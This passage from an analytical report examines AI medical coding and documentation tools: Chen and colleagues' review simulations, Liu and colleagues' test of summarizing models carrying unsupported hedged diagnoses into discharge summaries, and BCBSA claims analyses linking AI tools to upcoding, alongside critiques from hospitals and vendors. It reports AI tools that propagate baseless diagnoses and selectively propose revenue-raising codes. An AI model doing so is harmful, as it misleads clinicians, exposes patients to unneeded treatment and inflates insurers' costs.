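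Leaving out N17.9 changed the payment group for only about 1 patient in 28. The others presumably had another CC or MCC, or belonged to a group that does not depend on one. Patients in this database have an average of 15.8 codes, so a second qualifying diagnosis is common. The payment group may change more often at a community hospital, where patients usually have fewer serious conditions.

Models' errors could cost more than these percentages suggest, for two reasons. First, Chen and colleagues deleted one code at a time, but a model that misses the kidney injury may also miss the patient's other CC, and the two omissions together can change a group that neither would change alone. Second, they did not test adding an unsupported code. Patients without kidney injury are generally less sick and probably have fewer other CCs, so a false N17.9 may well change the payment more often than a missing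 one.

Chen and colleagues found no sign that the classifier PLM-ICD was biased toward expensive codes when it assigned too many. About a third of its errors were extra codes from the same chapter or category as a correct one, split almost evenly between codes from cheap and expensive stays. This is mildly reassuring about bias toward higher payment, although some of the extra codes may have been diagnoses that the hospital failed to code.

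### Choosing which records to review

Hospitals would save the most labor if coders reviewed only some of a model's output. Chen and colleagues simulated this with PLM-ICD, which had an F1 of 0.593 without review. For each reviewed stay, they replaced the model's codes with the reference codes, as if the coder had corrected every mistake.

Reviewing a random 20% of stays raised F1 to 0.678, and reviewing the 20% about which the model was least confident raised it to 0.679. Reviewing the 20% with the highest estimated financial risk raised it to 0.742. When the simulated reviewers missed 30% of the errors, F1 for the risk-based review fell to 0.698, which is still higher than the 0.678 from random review by reviewers who missed none.

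The result for confidence is useful because many tools show a confidence score next to each suggestion, and a hospital might be tempted to check only the doubtful ones. The advantage of the financial-risk method is harder to interpret. Its score adds up a value for every expected error in a stay and multiplies the total by the weight of the stay, so it favors patients with long code lists, where a review corrects more codes at once. The score is also a weak indicator of payment. In the deletion experiment, the value the method gives each code had only a weak, non-significant correlation with how often deleting that code changed the MS-DRG.

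No coders took part in the simulation. It allowed for reviewers who overlook mistakes, but not for reviewers who replace a correct code with a wrong one, as the best coder in the older Taiwanese study may have done.

### Doubtful diagnoses that begin in the notes

An unsupported diagnosis can also enter the record before coding starts. Language models now draft many clinical notes, and other models summarize those notes later in the stay. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, November 2026) tested whether a doubtful diagnosis from the first model still appears in the second model's summary.

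The researchers used the notes from 300 hospital stays in MIMIC-III. For each stay, the model Qwen3.8 27B reworded one passage, then made a second version that added a diagnosis found nowhere in the patient's record, worded as possible or suspected. Another model received all the notes with one of the two versions and wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary. The researchers counted a diagnosis as carried over if it appeared in the summary only when the notes contained the second version.

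The main reader, Gemma 4 26B, carried over 24.6% of the added diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main condition and 16.1% of those that rarely do, a difference that could be due to chance. Among five other readers, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first kind and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. The two models that wrote the best summaries of the original notes also carried over the most added diagnoses.

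The readers turned a possible diagnosis into a confirmed one in at most 0.6% of cases. They were instructed in the prompt to keep any hedge exactly as it appeared in the notes. The usual measures of summary quality hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only those would not notice the problem.

The added diagnoses were meant to be baseless, but a clinician on the team who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries judged that only 14 of the additions were open questions that the record did not support. Seven of these 14 had reached the summary, and the clinician thought that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Seven in 14 does not estimate how often such diagnoses carry over, because Liu and colleagues deliberately filled half of the sample with ones that had. Wording also made a difference. When a second model, Nemotron, wrote shorter additions,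 the main reader carried over 10.2% and 8.3%. Nearly all the additions used the official title of an ICD code, which doctors seldom do, so the rates for real notes could be quite different.

Nobody in the experiment assigned codes to the summary. But the hospital course is part of the discharge summary, and inpatient coders are allowed to code a diagnosis that is still "possible" at discharge, so a hedge that looks harmless to a clinician can lead to a code.

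In the pneumonia case, suppose that creatinine rises only from 0.9 to 1.0, but a drafting tool writes "possible acute kidney injury" in a progress note. The summarizing model repeats the phrase, and the doctor signs the discharge summary without removing it. The coder can then assign N17.9, which moves the stay from group 195 to 194. The code passes the claims edit because it is valid, and a coder who checks the suggestion against the notes will accept it because the doctor's signed statement supports it.

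The doctor could still stop the error by deleting the phrase before signing, or the coder could stop it by comparing the phrase with the creatinine values and sending a validation query. Liu and colleagues did not test either safeguard. The comparison with creatinine values is possible only if the coder, or the coding model, has the laboratory results as well as the notes.

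## Claims data from hospitals that use AI coding tools

No trial has counted how many of a model's mistakes coders let through, but insurers have the resulting bills. In 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of American health insurers, published two analyses of hospital claims and blamed AI tools for a rise in the share of patients billed as complicated cases. Hospitals and software companies reply that the tools find real conditions that coders used to miss.

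Claims data can't show whether AI coding tools invent codes, because automatic checks reject invented codes before payment. The data are relevant to missing measurements, but they complicate the question. BCBSA says the commercial tools already read laboratory results, and it complains that they propose too many diagnoses.

### The September 2026 estimate

Billing for more severe care cost the Blue Cross insurers an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023, according to the Reuters report *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of that. The share of inpatient stays classified as medically complex rose from 37% to 40%, according to *AI tools for health generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Baig, 2026). The insurers cover over 100 million people, so the total is about $9 per member over two years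 if the estimate covers all of them.

BCBSA's main example is major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, codes for partial intestinal blockage rose 55% among these patients, and codes for acidosis rose 33%. Razia Hashmi, a BCBSA vice president, told Reuters that treatment had not increased to match. Hospitals diagnosed anemia, for example, without giving more blood transfusions. Her colleague Luke Chalker concluded that AI "is identifying more billable conditions, not sicker patients".

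News reports of the analysis do not explain how it identified the hospitals that use AI. An earlier BCBSA study, from March 2026, did not identify them.

### How the March study measured coding

Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, used commercial claims from Blue Cross plans with about 62 million members, for stays between April 2022 and March 2025. They counted a stay as complex if its payment group indicated a CC or an MCC, and they excluded payment groups that have no severity levels.

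The cost estimate is the actual cost of the 2024-2025 stays minus what they would have cost if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022-2023 level. In a made-up example, 1,000 stays cost $20,000 each if complex and $12,000 if not. If the complex share rises from 37% to 40%, 30 more stays cost an extra $8,000 each, so the estimate is $240,000. This method removes the effect of price increases, but it includes the extra cost of all 30 stays even if some of those patients really were sicker.

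Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient cost per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing* gives national figures of roughly $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care that "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding. (The $663 million is easy to confuse with September's $653 million, which covers secondary diagnoses over a different period.)

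The study then compared the 10% of hospitals where complex stays had increased most with all the others. The table shows the share of stays coded as complex in four of the study's twelve quarters.

| Hospitals | Apr-Jun 2022 | Jan-Mar 2023 | Oct-Dec 2023 | Jan-Mar 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest-growing tenth | 46.8% | 50.3% | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| All others | 51.2% | 53.4% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

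Wennberg and colleagues reasonably take the gap as a sign that something in the first group of hospitals drove the change. But they chose that group for its growth, so it was bound to have grown faster. It also started 4.4 points below the others, so about a third of its 13-point rise only brought it level with them.

The timing fits the AI explanation less well than the study suggests. The fastest-growing tenth of hospitals had gained 7.4 of their 13 points by the last quarter of 2023, and Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022 and 2023 as the baseline period before significant AI adoption. Some of the remaining rise is seasonal, because complex stays are more common in the autumn and winter quarters and the study compares a spring quarter with a winter one. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2025, the other hospitals rose by 2.0 points, not the 4.2 that the study reports for the whole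 period. The fastest-growing tenth still rose by 9.5 points, so the season doesn't explain much of their growth.

The evidence for AI's role is circumstantial. Wennberg and colleagues cite a 2024 government survey in which nearly 33% of hospitals reported using generative AI, and a survey of 43 nonprofit hospital respondents in which 45% were testing or deploying autonomous coding. They also list press releases in which vendors name their customers, but do not report whether the fastest-growing hospitals were among them.

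### Anemia after childbirth

The study's most detailed evidence concerns D62, the code for anemia from acute blood loss, in women who had just given birth. Wennberg and colleagues measured treatment by blood transfusions because claims record them reliably. They compared hospitals where the share of births with the code had grown by more than 30% to the other hospitals.

| Hospitals | D62, Apr-Jun 2022 | D62, Jan-Mar 2025 | Transfusion, Apr-Jun 2022 | Transfusion, Jan-Mar 2025 |
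|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in D62 | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Transfusion rates, described in the study as relatively flat, rose by half in the first group, although the numbers are small and rounded. If the additional patients had been as ill as those coded in 2022, the transfusion rate would have roughly tripled along with the codes, to about 2.5%. Most of the added diagnoses must therefore have been for milder anemia or for patients without anemia.

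These hospitals had also started at half the rate of the others. About half of their increase brought them up to the others' 8.2% and could be a correction of earlier under-coding. The rest took them well above hospitals treating similar patients, which is harder to explain that way.

One Blue Cross plan audited charts at a hospital system with some of the fastest growth in the country. The system coded D62 in 2.9% of its maternity admissions in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. The plan reviewed cases with its obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for postpartum anemia.

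This chart review is the strongest evidence in the study because it is the only part that checks the diagnosis against the chart. But the insurer picked an extreme case, its own staff did the review, and the study gives neither the number of charts nor the criteria.

If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of the system's maternity patients had the condition, yet ordinary hospitals in the study code it in about 8% of theirs. Either this system's patients were unusually healthy, or the auditors' criteria would also reject many codes at ordinary hospitals. The same audit at a hospital with steady coding would have shown which.

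### When the tool can see the laboratory results

Most research models read only the notes. Wennberg and colleagues write that commercial coding tools can also scan laboratory results and problem lists, and propose additional billable diagnoses. A model with that access should miss fewer conditions, but it also has far more chances to suggest one that doesn't matter.

Suppose a woman's hemoglobin is 12.5 g/dL before delivery and 9.8 the next day, and her doctor writes only that she is recovering well. A tool that reads the laboratory table can draft a query to the doctor about the drop. If the doctor answers "acute blood loss anemia", the query may have caught a real diagnosis that the hospital would have missed, or the drop may have been harmless and nobody treated it or followed it up. In the second case, the hospital shouldn't bill D62, the code for this anemia, even though a doctor has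 signed for it. If the tool adds D62 without a query, the code is unsupported whether or not the anemia is real.

Low sodium shows how large the effect could be. In the Japanese chart study by Okada and colleagues, about 23% of admissions had a low sodium value, but only 1% had the code. A tool that turned every low value into a diagnosis would produce about 23 times as many codes, each supported by a real laboratory result. Dashevsky (2026), in *How AI Documentation Tools Are Making Upcoding Worse*, notes that hospitals lose revenue whenever a note mentions mildly low sodium that is never coded.

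Vital signs could have a similar effect. According to PYMNTS's *AI Deployed by Both Hospitals and Insurers in Payment War*, Sarah London, chief executive of the insurer Centene, told investors that in some places patients who arrive at the emergency department with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis". She was not reporting a measured rate. Fever is one of the signs in the older definition of sepsis, so a tool that applied that definition to a table of temperatures could well produce this pattern.

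How a hospital uses the laboratory data matters as much as whether the tool has them. In the earlier invented example of 100 patients, the notes left out 20 kidney injuries and included 10 that the creatinine values did not support. A tool that asked doctors about all 30 would raise the number of billed cases from 70 to the correct 80. One that asked only about the 20 missing diagnoses would raise it to 90, even though every question would be justified. Vendors have a reason to build the second kind, since only the missing diagnoses bring in money. One vendor, SmarterDx, advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent, according to Wennberg and colleagues.

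### The replies from hospitals and vendors

Both sides broadly agree that the tools increase billing, but they disagree about whether the added codes are right. Kim (2026), in *AI was supposed to cut health care costs*, reports that the consulting firm PwC also found that hospitals using AI bill more per visit. Vendors report increases too, in press releases and case studies listed by Wennberg and colleagues. Ambience reports a 4% increase in coding complexity at John Muir Health, Arintra a 5.1% gain in revenue at Mercyhealth, and SmarterDx $11.3 million a year at McLaren Health Care. These figures come from the sellers, but unlike BCBSA's, they are for named hospitals that had the tools.

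Vendors argue that they are. According to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs*, the companies say their tools can correct years of under-documentation and that the fault lies with the billing system. HFMA (2026) quotes a similar argument from the hospital side, that the March figures reflect more accurate documentation. The chart studies make this plausible, since they found that hospitals often leave out codes for conditions that patients have. They don't show that the particular codes added since 2023 are correct, however, and the one audit that checked some of them found that most were not. Hashmi accepts that correct coding may play a part. Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, quotes her as saying that "technology-enabled upcoding" is nonetheless the likelier explanation. (Upcoding means billing for a more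 serious condition than the patient had.)

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published in August, a month before the second analysis, calls such claims unsubstantiated. Its other explanations for the rise are an aging population with more chronic disease, the move of simpler cases to outpatient care, and changes in coding guidelines. It also stresses that people still validate the codes.

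The move to outpatient care is a plausible explanation because it raises the share of complex stays without any change in coding. If 37 of 100 stays are complex and between seven and eight of the simple ones move to outpatient clinics, the share becomes 40%, which would match the whole rise in the September analysis. But this can't explain the childbirth figures, because hospitals did not move births to outpatient care between 2022 and 2025. An aging population also can't explain why one hospital system's D62 rate across all admissions rose from 5.8% to 10.9% while its local competitors' rate rose from 4.5% to 5.1%.

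The Association's own evidence that patients are sicker is weak. The Association cites a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. The index is the average payment weight of a hospital's stays, so it goes up whenever hospitals add codes that change the payment group, even if patients are no sicker.

RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a commentary on BCBSA's work on blood-loss anemia, makes the better objection that the insurers misunderstand the rules for reporting a secondary diagnosis. A woman who has repeated blood counts and takes iron tablets may meet those rules without a transfusion, so flat transfusion rates show that the added cases were mostly mild, not that they were false. RACmonitor also disputes BCBSA's statement that each secondary diagnosis lets a hospital bill more, and is clearly right. When Chen and colleagues deleted the code D62 from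 hospital stays in Boston, the payment group changed in only 8.6% of them. The share is probably higher among new mothers, who tend to have fewer other complications.

The American Hospital Association also accuses insurers of describing their members as sicker when their own payments depend on it, then cutting hospitals' payments through automated "downcoding" without reading the records. The association cites an estimate by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. This is a fair reason to treat insurers' analyses with caution, but it doesn't affect whether the anemia codes are correct.

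### What the bills cannot separate

Coded severity was rising long before language models. Wennberg and colleagues cite a study that found more Medicare stays with major complications between 2012 and 2016 without a matching rise in disease severity, and a federal inspector general's report that found a similar trend from 2014 to 2019. Crespin (2024) attributes up to two thirds of the growth in the most intensive hospital discharges in five states to upcoding. Hospitals raised coded severity with specialist staff and older software. An analysis that attributes any increase over a 2023 baseline to AI will therefore include any continuation of the earlier trend.

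Claims also don't record who or what first proposed a diagnosis. A D62 on a bill could come from a language model's suggestion, a rule in older software that flags low hemoglobin, a documentation specialist's query, or a doctor who started writing the diagnosis unprompted after a training session. Even when a model proposed it, a coder or doctor usually approved it, so two hospitals with the same software will produce different bills if one tells its staff to accept every suggestion and the other tells them to be strict.

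The hardest distinction is between newly noticed and unjustified diagnoses. The table sets out what three explanations for a rise in D62 would predict.

| Explanation | D62 codes | Transfusions | Hemoglobin of the added patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| More women bleed heavily | Up | Up | Low |
| Hospitals now code mild anemia that they used to miss | Up | Nearly flat | Moderately low |
| Hospitals code anemia in women who don't have it | Up | Flat | Near normal |

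Claims include codes and transfusions but not hemoglobin values. They can provide evidence against the first explanation, as the childbirth data do, but they aren't enough to distinguish the second from the third. Insurers need laboratory values to determine whether AI tools produce false diagnoses. The research models are limited by the lack of these same values.

### Official responses

Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare's agency CMS, told a conference in September that AI would "turbocharge" current billing systems and raise costs in the short term, though he expects long-term savings (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

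CMS has also requested information for possible new anti-fraud rules, called CRUSH (Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare), and the American Hospital Association (2026) replied in March. This request comes before any proposed rule, and federal regulators do not yet seem to have a rule or an audit program specifically for AI-assisted coding. Existing audits, such as the inspector general's on malnutrition, still apply, and their results would be the same whether a person or a program had suggested the code.

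Private insurers have moved faster. *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026) reports that they already use AI to audit claims and issue denials. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association says it and its member companies will use data to spot upcoding and set expectations for hospitals that use AI. Wennberg and colleagues want insurers to tie coded severity to objective clinical indicators and to treatment. Indicators such as hemoglobin would be a sensible test, but treatment is a riskier one, because an insurer that paid for anemia only after a transfusion would reject claims for genuine mild cases and give hospitals a reason to transfuse patients who don't need it.

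### A study that could tell them apart

A hospital could test all this by randomly assigning stays to three equal groups. In the first, the tool would store its suggestions without showing them to coders. In the second, it would show suggestions based on the notes alone, and in the third, suggestions based on notes and laboratory results. Patients in the three groups would be equally sick on average, so aging and the move to outpatient care could not explain any difference in codes. The difference between the second and third groups would measure the effect of laboratory data. A fourth group using the hospital's older software would show what the language model itself adds.

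The software would have to log each suggestion and query, and what the coder or doctor did with it, to separate the tool's proposals from the staff's decisions. Reviewers who don't know which group a stay belongs to would then read the full record for a random sample of stays, including stays without the code. They would judge whether a provider documented a condition that affected the patient's care and whether the measurements support it.

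Each group would need only about 900 births for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in D62 from 8% to 12% of births. The bigger difficulty is that coders and doctors may change their behavior in both groups. For example, a doctor who answers several queries about anemia may start writing the diagnosis for every patient, including those in the silent group, which would shrink the difference between groups. Having whole hospitals start using the tool at randomly chosen dates would reduce this problem, but the study would then need many more births because patients at the same hospital resemble each other.

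Insurers could also use the claims they already have to compare hospitals before and after they adopted a tool, identifying the hospitals from customer lists in vendors' press releases. They could then check whether codes for laboratory-defined conditions rose equally for conditions that increase payment and for those that don't. Both should rise if the tool only made coding more complete. A rise in only the codes that increase payment would suggest selective searching, although each added code might still be correct.
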